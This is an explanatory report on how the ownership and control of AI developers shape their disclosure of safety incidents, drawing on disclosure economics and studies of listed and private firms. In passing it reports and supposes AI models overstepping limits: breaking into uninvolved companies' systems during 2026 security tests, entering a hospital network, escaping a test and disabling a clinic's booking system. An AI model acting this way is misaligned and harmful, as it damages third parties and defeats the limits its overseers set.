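# How ownership structure shapes what AI developers reveal about safety incidents

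## Who owns the main AI developers, and how an incident becomes known

AI developers, the organisations that train large AI models and offer them to others for use, have very different owners. Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, while founders and private investors own the French company Mistral. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and the governments of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have developers of their own. Whoever owns the developer, a model may leak private data, give dangerous advice or, as happened to several developers during security tests in 2026, break into the systems of a company that was not involved in the test. Outsiders often hear of such an incident only because someone inside the developer decided to tell them, and owners have a say in who makes that decision.

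Ownership therefore plausibly shapes what the public learns, but this is hard to show. The direct evidence covers few firms and few events, and two of the most important firms, SpaceX and Anthropic, changed from privately held to publicly traded during 2026.

### Incidents, near misses and disclosure

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its intended limits in a way that could have caused harm. This includes near misses, such as a model under test entering a live hospital network but stopping before it changes anything. Developers can easily keep near misses quiet, since there is no injured party to complain and the developer may be the only one who knows.

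Disclosure means telling someone outside the company about an incident or risk. A developer may tell the victim, a regulator, investors or the public, and can tell one of them without telling the others. The disclosure lag is the time between the developer learning of an incident and the public learning of it. The reporting gap is the difference between the incidents that happened and those that outsiders know about.

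### Ownership and control

Owning a company means holding its shares, which give the holder a claim on its profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. Controlling it means having the power to appoint the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and can require the company to publish something or keep it private. In a simple company, each share carries one vote, so ownership and control go together. Almost none of the main American AI developers are structured this way.

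Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta but holds nearly 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each, according to *What's Happening* (2026), a publication of the Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic order that follows shareholder votes. At Alphabet, the parent of Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.7% of the votes at the end of 2025. Alphabet acknowledges in its annual report that this lets them elect every director. Outside shareholders at both companies have proposed giving every share one vote. These proposals won 26.5% support at Meta's 2026 annual meeting and 31.2% at Alphabet's, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. If the founders cast all their votes against, at least two thirds of the remaining votes at each company were in favour.

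Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates ownership from control more than any other main developer. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gives the trust the right to elect a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

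Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public shareholders split the other 49.9% of the votes, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their special share follows the split among the public's votes, which gives outside holders some influence. Amazon and Google hold shares that ordinarily have no vote. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that these come to roughly a tenth of the company. Before the listing, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority of the board.

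### The main developers in December 2026

A listed developer is one whose own or parent company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years. Microsoft has the simplest ownership structure of the three, with one class of ordinary shares and no controlling shareholder.

SpaceX is a new kind of AI developer because it is also a rocket company. It bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). xAI had earlier taken over the social network X, so all three are now part of one listed group. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the prospectus, he kept more than 80% afterwards and control of the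 board, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026).

Anthropic took less than six months to go public. It announced on 1 June that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, and it filed the public version on 26 October. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

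OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still privately held, but it too has sent the SEC a confidential draft filing for an initial public offering, which it announced on 8 June. The company had not settled on a date and referred to "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept control of the company when it reorganised in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, reports that the foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion, or around a quarter of the equity. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger.

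The same institute describes DeepSeek and Z.ai, the international name of the Chinese developer Zhipu, each as a "For-profit company", but only Zhipu is publicly traded. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, in the same week as its rival MiniMax. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose co-founder Liang Wenfeng controlled DeepSeek when its models became famous in early 2025. Mistral is also private. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, with a stake of about 11%.

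A state-owned developer is one that a government or government fund owns or controls. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in 2025. In China, the state-controlled carrier China Telecom trains its own language models.

| Developer | Who holds the shares | Who chooses the board | Class |
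|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Founders, public investors | Page and Brin | Listed |
| Meta | Founder, public investors | Zuckerberg | Listed |
| Microsoft | Public investors | Shareholders at large | Listed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, public investors | Musk | Listed |
| Anthropic | Founders, Amazon, Google, public investors | The trust (majority); mainly the founders (the rest) | Listed, close to nonprofit-controlled |
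| OpenAI | Foundation, Microsoft, other investors | OpenAI Foundation | Privately held and nonprofit-controlled |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Founders, funds, public investors | Shareholders | Listed |
| DeepSeek | Founder and associates | Founder | Privately held |
| Mistral | Founders, ASML, other investors | Founders and investors | Privately held |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Humain | Abu Dhabi; Saudi state fund | The governments | State-owned |
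| China Telecom | Chinese state, public investors | Chinese state | State-owned and listed |

Three rows each fall into two classes. OpenAI is both privately held and nonprofit-controlled, and listing its shares would end the private ownership but not necessarily the nonprofit control. China Telecom is controlled by the Chinese state and listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Anthropic is privately held and, less clearly, nonprofit-controlled. A nonprofit body chooses the board of a nonprofit-controlled developer, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust picks only a majority of the directors. Zhipu is close to being state-controlled, since Chinese local-government funds have invested in it, but on the usual account they do not control it.

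These overlaps limit what any comparison can show. If Anthropic discloses more than Meta after November 2026, a stock exchange listing cannot explain the difference, because both companies have one. The trust, the founders or the habits of the staff might explain it.

### From event to disclosure

An incident passes through several hands before the public hears of it, and it can stop at any of them.

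First, owners affect how often incidents happen, mostly through how much time and money they allow for testing and how quickly they want new products. Testing also produces incidents. A developer that never tests whether its models can hack will have no accidents in hacking tests, but may have worse ones after release.

Next, someone has to notice the incident. A developer needs logs of what its models did and people or software to review them, and a board can approve or cut that spending. A victim's security team or an outside evaluator may spot the intrusion first. The developer then no longer controls whether the incident becomes known, though it can still decide how much information to add.

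The third step is to record the incident and report it upward. Alphabet describes this process unusually clearly for privacy and security incidents. Its incident teams log each incident, and a working group from several departments reviews the significant ones. Any that might be material go to senior managers, who take advice from outside lawyers and make the final decision on disclosure. A board committee oversees the process. Alphabet describes no role for shareholders, but Page and Brin can influence the process indirectly by choosing the directors, who in turn choose the managers.

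The account is the company's own, and it covers only some kinds of incident. A chatbot that gave a user dangerous medical advice, or a model that got around a restriction in a test, would not obviously count as a privacy or security incident. Staff may never log an incident that fits none of the company's categories, and then nobody more senior can decide to publish it.

Boards also depend on what managers bring them. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, describes senior management as responsible for identifying the main risks and reporting them to the directors. Meta's board met eight times in 2025. A board that meets this often can set disclosure policy and ask hard questions afterwards, but managers will usually make the decisions in the first days after an incident. The division between board and managers matters less at Meta than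 elsewhere, because its chairman and chief executive also controls the votes and can intervene directly at every step. The same is true of Musk at SpaceX.

Last comes the question of whom to tell, and each audience has its own gate.

*The victim* needs to know about the incident to repair the damage, and the developer can often tell it privately. A victim with its own customers to reassure may also prefer to keep the incident quiet, so telling the victim does not guarantee that anyone else finds out.

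A regulator learns of an incident if the law requires the developer to report it or the developer does so voluntarily. If the developer is state-owned, the government that would receive the report may also be the owner, and it can know all about the incident without the public learning of it.

*Investors* are the intended audience of US securities law. Its test is financial materiality, which means whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. The answer depends heavily, though not entirely, on the company's size. Meta's operating income was $83.28 billion in 2025, so an incident that cost it $10 million would have taken about 0.01% of that. The same loss could threaten a small developer. A large parent company's filings can also omit news about its AI arm. SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing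 left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders, Bloomberg Government reported. The complaint concerned staff rather than safety, and the group owned no SpaceX shares, but it shows how a parent company's view of what is worth mentioning can limit what investors learn. In a private company, the main investors may have seats on the board and can learn of an incident as insiders, under a duty of confidence, without any public disclosure.

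*The public* learns what a developer chooses to publish and whatever the other audiences, journalists or departing staff reveal. Small shareholders can press for more, within limits. One proposal at Meta's 2026 meeting called for a report on how the company oversees its use of data in AI, which the board opposed as unnecessary. The Adrian Dominican Sisters point out that no such proposal can win a majority at Meta unless Zuckerberg agrees.

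### Why counting reports misleads

Comparing developers by the number of incidents each has made public can mislead, because developers may detect and disclose different shares of their incidents. Suppose developer A has 40 incidents in a year, detects half of them and discloses half of what it detects. Developer B has 20 incidents, detects 90% and discloses 90% of those. A would disclose 10 incidents and B about 16, even though A had twice as many incidents as B.

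| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 20 |
| Detected | 20 | 18 |
| Disclosed | 10 | about 16 |
| Detected but withheld | 10 | about 2 |
| Never detected | 20 | 2 |

Outsiders see 10 incidents at A and 16 at B. B is twice as safe and looks more than half as bad again. The arithmetic behind the table is a single product:

known incidents = incidents that happened × share detected × share disclosed

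An outsider sees only the number of known incidents. Ten could mean ten accidents at a company that finds and reports all of them, or a hundred at one that finds and reports one in ten. Changes in the number over time mislead in the same way. If better monitoring raised A's detection rate from 50% to 90%, its public count would rise by 80%, from 10 to 18, with no change in how its models behaved.

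Ownership may affect all three factors at once, and not always in the same direction. Pressure for fast releases could add incidents while fear of lawsuits reduces the share disclosed, leaving the public count unchanged. The example also makes the companies look better by treating disclosure as random, when a developer that publishes half of the incidents it finds may well publish the milder half.

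The last two rows of the table call for different remedies. A law that forced A to disclose every incident it detected would double its public count to 20, but another 20 would remain unknown to everyone, including A. Only better detection, by the developer or someone else, would find those. The law also risks giving developers a reason to look less hard for incidents, since they would have to disclose any they found.

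Raw counts therefore cannot be used to rank types of owner. A fairer test needs incidents that outsiders can confirm independently, or several developers that had similar incidents at about the same time. Researchers could then compare how soon each developer noticed the problem, whom it told and how long it took for the public to find out.

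## When a company chooses to reveal bad news: the theory

Before comparing how developers handled similar incidents, it helps to work out what each stood to gain or lose by speaking. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the early 1980s. A seller knows the quality of what it sells, whether a product or shares in a company, and buyers do not. The seller can prove what it knows or keep quiet, but the law or an auditor stops it from lying. Its choice depends mostly on how buyers interpret silence.

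### Why silence can look worse than bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

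The argument works from the top down, as Smith shows with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. In the example, grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each student decides whether to reveal theirs.

1. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9.
2. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now looks worse than they are, so they reveal their grades too. The average of those still silent falls to 2.45.
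3. Students above 2.45 then speak up, and the silent average falls to about 2.2.
4. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by speaking.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved that a salesman who can hold back facts about a product but cannot misstate them does best to tell buyers everything. Buyers respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable. Economists call this result unravelling.

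If AI developers behaved as this theory predicts, there would be little need for reporting laws. A developer with one minor incident would publish it to show that it had not had a major one, and the developer with the next-worst record would then do the same. Grossman concluded that there is no case for a disclosure law when disclosure is free, but he told readers to treat that conclusion with "extreme caution" because it does not hold when disclosure is costly.

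Unravelling also requires that outsiders know the company has the information and can check what it tells them. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can even verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. An AI developer can publish an incident, but it cannot easily prove that its logs contain no others. The safest developers, whose good news is that nothing happened, should start the unravelling, but without outside inspection they may have no convincing way to do it.

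Readers also have limited time. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can absorb only a few of the many facts a salesman has, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer summarising results from hundreds of safety tests is in a similar position to the salesman.

### When disclosure is costly

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how the unravelling stops when disclosure burdens the company, either because the information takes work to prepare and check or because competitors learning it would do harm. At an AI developer, engineers might have to spend weeks reconstructing what a model did, or attackers might copy the method.

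Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its managers know the value and want the highest price for its shares. If they disclose, investors pay the true value minus the cost, c. If they stay silent, investors pay the average value of all silent companies. Call the value below which companies stay silent T. Silent companies then lie between 0 and T, so their average value is T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

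T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. A company worth 0.15 would be left with 0.05 after disclosing, so it stays silent, because investors pay 0.1 for the shares of a silent company. A company worth 0.3 discloses, because it keeps 0.2 by doing so. A cost equal to a tenth of the best company's value therefore keeps a fifth of all companies silent, and at a cost of 0.5 no company discloses.

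In this model, investors know that a silent company has bad news, but not whether the news is mediocre or terrible. Companies with mediocre news stay silent because setting themselves apart from those with terrible news is not worth the cost.

Smith points out that disclosure moves money between good and bad companies but does not raise share prices on average, so owners as a group lose whatever it costs. In the example, the average company is worth 0.5 if everyone stays silent and 0.42 if 80% of companies pay 0.1 to disclose. Owners would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, which is one possible motive for a blanket policy of not commenting on security matters. Society may still gain from disclosure, since the same details that take away a developer's advantage could help a rival fix the same flaw.

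### When outsiders cannot tell what a company knows

A company may also stay silent innocently, because it has no information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information that competitors could not use against them. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea that investors cannot tell whether a silent company knows nothing or is hiding something.

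Take the same companies, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and make disclosure free. Each company now learns its own value with probability p, and one that learns nothing cannot prove its ignorance. The silent group has two parts. A share 1 − p of all companies know nothing, and their average value is ½. Another share, pT, know that their value is below T and keep quiet, and their average value is T/2. Investors pay the average for the whole group, and at the threshold this equals T:

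[(1 − p) × ½ + pT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pT] = T

Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If a company has an even chance of knowing its value, T is about 0.41, so a company that knows its value hides it about 41% of the time. If the chance is 90%, T falls to about 0.24. T reaches zero, meaning full unravelling, only when everyone is certain that the company knows its value.

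Some companies will hide bad news whenever investors are unsure whether a company has any news to disclose. If every informed company disclosed, investors would take silence to mean ignorance and pay the average price for a silent company's shares. A company with terrible news would then do better by keeping quiet and passing for an ignorant one.

| Chance of knowing (p) | Threshold (T) | Know and disclose | Know and stay silent | Do not know |
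|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Between the first and third rows, better detection more than doubles the amount disclosed but hardly changes the amount concealed. This is because companies that know their value hide it less often, but more companies have information they could hide. Concealment falls substantially only once detection is nearly complete.

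For AI developers, p is outsiders' estimate of the chance that a developer would have noticed an incident. A developer known to search its logs thoroughly can hide less, because nobody will believe that it missed a serious break-in. One that does not search, or that searches without telling anyone, can plausibly claim that it noticed nothing. This is a reason to care whether outsiders can see a developer's monitoring, as well as whether the monitoring exists.

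The model treats p as fixed, though a developer can choose how hard to look. Investors give the developer little reason to look harder, because the average share price in the example is 0.5 whatever the value of p. Visible spending on better logs would not raise that average. The developer would need another reason to search, such as fixing a fault before it does more damage.

News from other companies also weakens the excuse. Jiang's lecture slides, *Module 4* (2025), list bad news from industry peers among the things that prompt a company to release its own. If one developer finds that its model escaped from a test, outsiders will expect its rivals to have checked for the same thing. In a related case described by Jung and Kwon, investors learn bad news independently, and managers then reveal what they had withheld to show that matters are less bad than feared.

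### Liability and leaks

So far a company that stays silent has kept its secret for good. In practice a victim may trace the intrusion, or an employee may talk to a journalist. A developer deciding whether to wait can compare two amounts, and should disclose when:

q × F > S

Here q is the chance that the incident comes out even if the developer stays silent, F is what the developer loses if that happens, and S is what it loses by disclosing the incident now. F includes the damage from the news itself plus any further harm from concealing it, such as fines, lawsuits and lost trust. S includes the same damage plus the work of preparing the disclosure, minus any harm the developer would have suffered because its silence looked suspicious.

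Suppose the news would cost a developer $10 million however it came out, preparing a report would cost $2 million, and a leak after concealment would add $20 million. Disclosure would then cost $12 million (S) and a leak would cost $30 million (F), so the developer should disclose if the chance of a leak is above 40%. If concealment added $50 million instead, the threshold would fall to 20%.

A leak becomes much more likely as more people know about an incident. If each person independently had a 2% chance of talking, ten people would produce a leak about 18% of the time and fifty people about 64% of the time. When only a handful of engineers saw a near miss and it left no trace on anyone else's system, the chance of exposure can easily be too low to prompt the company to disclose it.

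Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of disclosure even when the law requires it. The legal duty changes those costs and benefits by adding a penalty for companies caught withholding information. If companies simply compare the two, raising either the penalty or the chance of detection should always produce more disclosure.

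Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that a seller who must compensate buyers for withholding information may disclose less often as the damages or the chance of detection rise. This is probably because buyers will pay more for something that comes with a possible payout, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the government, or damages paid to a hospital, would not raise the price of shares in this way, because the buyers of the shares would not receive the money.

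Any kind of penalty can also discourage the search for information. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2016) found that stricter enforcement does this, even as it reduces selective reporting.

### How ownership changes each term

The table applies these terms to the four types of owner. Its entries are starting points based on reasoning, and a developer with two types of owner would be described by a combination of two rows.

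| Type of developer | Would outsiders expect it to know? (p) | Cost of speaking (S) | Chance of a leak (q) | Cost if it leaks (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Yes near reporting dates; less clear for an AI unit in a large group | Immediate fall in share price; evidence for lawsuits | High, with many analysts and journalists watching | High, since investors can sue over concealment |
| Privately held | Hard for the public to judge | Harder fundraising; lost customers | Lower, except at famous developers | Lower, mainly lost customers and funders |
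| Nonprofit-controlled | More so if its mission includes studying risks | Lower if directors value public knowledge | Higher if staff put the mission first | High, since its reputation rests on trust |
| State-owned | The government may know; the public cannot tell | Political embarrassment; official secrecy | Low where the press is weak | Low at home, higher with foreign customers |

Listed developers come closest to the theoretical models, which assume that managers care only about the current share price. Their fixed reporting dates matter because investors expect managers to have reviewed the business by then. But disclosure and concealment both have more serious consequences than at a private company, so listing alone does not determine which a company will choose. Large corporate groups have the least reason to tell investors about small incidents. A controlling founder such as Mark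 Zuckerberg at Meta is freer than most chief executives to accept a temporary fall in the share price.

Unravelling may work quite well among the main investors in a privately held developer, because a large funder can demand to see its records and treat a refusal as bad news. Members of the public don't have that leverage.

Nonprofit control should make a developer more willing to disclose bad news if its directors value public knowledge for its own sake. A nonprofit mission may also earn the developer more benefit of the doubt. Jiang argues that companies with better prospects disclose less because investors interpret their silence more kindly. Smith shows that this does not always happen. If a good reputation raises every possible value by the same amount, the threshold for disclosure rises equally and the chance of disclosure stays the same. A reputation for safety could therefore make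 a developer more open, because it has more to lose from a cover-up, or let it keep quiet without raising suspicion.

Under state ownership, knowledge of an incident may not lead to a penalty, because a government that fined the developer would be punishing its own company. The government may also regard a break-in as a military secret. A state-owned developer that wants to sell abroad has more reason to be open, at least with foreign customers.

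### Harm to people who own no shares

All these models concern what information is worth to someone buying a product or shares, but most of the harm from an AI incident may fall on other people. Suppose an AI model under test disables a clinic's booking system, causing $5 million of harm to patients, and the developer settles with the clinic for $100,000. Investors care about the $100,000 and any damage to the company's reputation. The developer will take the rest of the $5 million into account only if someone can make it pay or if its managers care about patients for their own sake. Unravelling cannot help the clinic, because the clinic isn't a buyer and can't respond to the developer's silence by offering a lower price.

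Outsiders may also not know what to ask. Grossman accepted that a general duty to disclose appears useful when a product has so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know which to ask about. But he worried that sellers would protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing so much that readers could no longer pick out what mattered.

Audiences can also want different things. A model that breaks into a secure network looks dangerous to a regulator but may look impressively capable to an investor. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that when companies are unsure what their audience wants, those with extreme information may stay silent while those with middling information disclose it. It cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most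 likely.

Real managers also volunteer bad news more often than the models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits over delay, and the basic models include neither motive. This is a reason to trust the direction of each prediction below more than its size.

### Predictions

1. Developers of every type will publish mild incidents more readily than serious ones, except where a serious incident is likely to come out anyway.
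2. Disclosures will cluster. Once a developer, victim or researcher reveals an incident, other developers with similar ones will come forward soon afterwards, whoever owns them.
3. Developers that visibly search their logs, or let outsiders search them, will disclose a larger share of what they find. This may matter more than who owns them.
4. Listed developers will tell investors about incidents that could move the share price and leave smaller ones out of their securities filings. The larger the parent company, the more it will leave out.
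5. Listing will bring longer general warnings about risk and fewer voluntary details about particular incidents.
6. Privately held developers will tell major investors and affected customers more than they tell the public. For incidents of similar severity, their disclosure lags will be longer than those of listed developers.
7. Nonprofit-controlled developers will disclose more of the near misses that no outsider would have discovered. Their lead will shrink as they come to depend more on outside capital.
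8. State-owned developers will disclose the least to the public, even where their governments are fully informed. Most exceptions will involve victims or customers abroad.
9. Heavier penalties for concealment will work best where someone also checks that developers are looking for incidents. Elsewhere, some developers will respond by looking less.

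## What research on listed and private companies has found

There are too few AI developers to test these predictions statistically, but economists have tested similar ideas on coal mines, factories and many thousands of European companies. Their research addresses whether listed or privately held companies have more accidents, and which are more open about bad news. These are separate questions, because a company could run a dangerous mine and still report every injury. The studies broadly find that listed companies are somewhat more open than private ones on average, with important exceptions. They do not find that listed companies are safer, and in coal mining, mines with listed owners appear to be more dangerous.

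### Why the two are hard to compare

Comparing accidents at listed and private companies requires records from both. In the United States, listed companies publish audited accounts and report important events to the SEC, while most private companies don't have to disclose either. The few that publish voluntarily are probably not typical. Useful comparisons therefore come mostly from settings where both kinds of company must report the same facts. European law requires limited companies to file annual accounts whether or not they are listed. American coal mines must report accidents, output and hours worked to a federal agency, and many American employers must keep a standard log of injuries that inspectors can demand.

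Listed and private companies can differ even when their records are equal, because companies choose whether to list. Those that do tend to be larger, and their founders may differ in how much risk they like to take. Researchers can measure and adjust for size and industry, but they can rarely do the same for a founder's attitude to risk.

Researchers can estimate the effect of ownership by following the same workplace as its owner changes. Imagine that injuries at a factory fall from seven per 100 workers to five after its parent company leaves the stock exchange, while injuries at similar factories with no change of owner fall from seven to six. The researcher attributes one injury per 100 workers of the factory's decline to the new owner, and the other to whatever was improving safety at all the factories. This method, known as difference-in-differences, accounts for permanent features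 of the factory, such as its location or the work it does, but not for whatever led the owner to sell at that moment.

Companies under the same reporting rule may still fail to detect or record some accidents, so a falling injury rate could mean safer work or more careless record-keeping. The best safety studies check injury rates against deaths, which are much harder to hide, or against surprise inspections, which do not depend on the company's own records.

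### How private companies report

One simple test of a company's openness is how soon its accounts show a loss. If demand for a factory's products collapses, the company can write down the factory's value at once or let the loss appear gradually over several years. Ball and Shivakumar (2005), in *Earnings quality in UK private firms*, compared listed and private British companies, which followed much the same accounting rules, and found that the private ones were slower to recognise losses. This is probably because a private company's lenders and main shareholders can question its managers directly, so they rely less on its published accounts. Burgstahler, Hail and Leuz (2006) found that private companies across the European Union manipulated their reported profits more than listed ones, and that both kinds did so less in countries with strong legal systems.

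*Organizational Structure and Earnings Quality of Private and Public Firms* (Bonacchi, Marra and Zarowin, 2019) later found that, in a European sample, private companies had better accounts than listed ones with a similar structure. The paper separated business groups, meaning parent companies with subsidiaries, from standalone firms. Every listed company in the sample belonged to a group, whereas many private ones stood alone, and the standalone firms' poor accounts lowered the private average. In Bocconi University's *Morning Knowledge /6. Corporate Reports*, Marra attributes the listed companies' worse accounts to their strong incentive to overstate profits to please the market in the short term.

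The UK was the exception, with listed companies having more reliable accounts than private ones. Marra attributes this to strong investor protection and effective enforcement. Ball and Shivakumar studied only British companies, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Together they suggest that a stock exchange listing improves reporting where the rules are enforced, but may make it worse without enforcement.

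Private companies' decisions not to disclose are easier to study in Germany. From 1987 German law required private limited companies to publish annual accounts, but local courts did little to punish those that refused, and only about 10% complied. In November 2006, under pressure from the European Commission, Germany passed a law introducing repeated fines of €2,500 to €25,000. Compliance rose to about 90%. Researchers could then examine the accounts of companies that had previously withheld them to see what those companies had in common.

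Bernard (2016), in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, studied 31,305 companies, each with more than about €4 million in assets. Even among these larger firms, 55% had withheld their accounts until the new law. Bernard suspected that companies with heavy debts and little cash were hiding their finances from competitors, since a rival that knows a company is weak can cut prices to drive it out of the market. Heavily indebted companies were more likely to have withheld their accounts, and the effect grew as debts rose. A company with debts one standard deviation above its industry average was 3.7 percentage points more likely to have withheld its accounts than a company one standard deviation below. The likelihood rose by 8.3 points between the average and two standard deviations above it.

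These effects are modest, given that more than half of all the companies did not publish their accounts, and the characteristics Bernard measured explain only a small part of which companies published. Some owners may have preferred privacy. But two checks support fear of rivals as one motive. Among 38,532 similar British companies, which had long faced enforcement, almost none had avoided filing, and debt made no difference to whether they filed. In Germany, indebted companies that had previously hidden their accounts tended to fare worse afterwards, for instance by losing market share.

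More profitable companies were also more likely to have stayed silent, by 3.3 percentage points for an increase of two standard deviations in profitability. This doesn't fit the simplest theory of disclosure, in which a company with good news always wants to publish it. It makes sense if competitors are reading, because they can imitate a highly profitable company or attack one with heavy debts. An AI developer could likewise hide an incident to avoid showing rivals a weakness or revealing how capable its unreleased model was.

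### How listed companies handle bad news

Listing does not make managers volunteer bad news promptly. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, tested for delay by comparing how share prices react to good and bad news. If managers let good news leak out early but hold back bad news, investors will have guessed much of the good news before the company announces it, and the bad news will surprise them more. Share prices did move more on bad announcements than on good ones, both when companies changed their dividends and when managers issued profit forecasts.

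The gap between the two reactions shrank after the SEC introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure in 2000, according to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a short review of the research. The rule bars companies from giving important information to favoured analysts and investors before everyone else. The rule may not have sped up the release of bad news, since the gap would also shrink if managers stopped leaking good news.

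Kothari and colleagues could not see what managers knew, so they inferred the delay from share prices. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, used unusually heavy short selling as a sign that a company had a problem it had not announced. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Managers of heavily shorted companies released less bad news, which again suggests withholding, though the tendency was weaker where the risk of lawsuits was high.

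Cyberattacks are a better parallel for AI incidents, because a company can know about one for months while outsiders know nothing. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne gathered 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them by what the company had done. They summarised their findings in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

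| What the company did | Attacks | Average number of analysts following the company |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time | 143 | 14.1 |
| Knew for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it | 47 | 9.9 |
| Dismissed the attack as immaterial once it was known | 86 | 18.6 |

Companies had withheld about a quarter of the attacks they did not call immaterial. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because the table cannot include withheld attacks that never became public.

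The withheld attacks appear to have been worse. In the month after an attack became known, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% when the company had disclosed it and 3.56% when outsiders had exposed it. Some of the larger fall may be investors punishing the concealment, although Amir and colleagues tried to separate that effect from the severity of the attack and still found a difference. Measures that do not rely on share prices also suggest that withheld attacks were worse, but the evidence is weaker. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3. Companies' own estimates put the damage at 1.8% of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 cases had estimates and the difference could be due to chance.

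The price falls also give a rough idea of how much suspicion it takes to make managers speak. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the worst loss a company would willingly reveal, that worst loss is twice the average, or 1.44%. A company at this point does equally well by staying silent, when investors already mark down its shares for the chance that it is hiding something. The chance that balances the two is:

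2 × 0.72% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%

Managers therefore disclosed attacks when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that the company was hiding one. If the 3.56% includes punishment for hiding the attack, the attack itself did less damage than that, and the true threshold is above 40%.

Amir and colleagues suspect that companies withhold attacks mostly because they fear lawsuits, rather than because they believe the attacks were trivial. But they found that high-technology companies, which investors sue most often, were more likely to disclose. Both can be true because a lawsuit almost always follows, whether the company discloses the attack or someone else exposes it. Silence therefore helps only a company that expects to keep the attack secret. Companies that withheld attacks also had weaker internal controls and fewer analysts following them.

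### Who has more accidents

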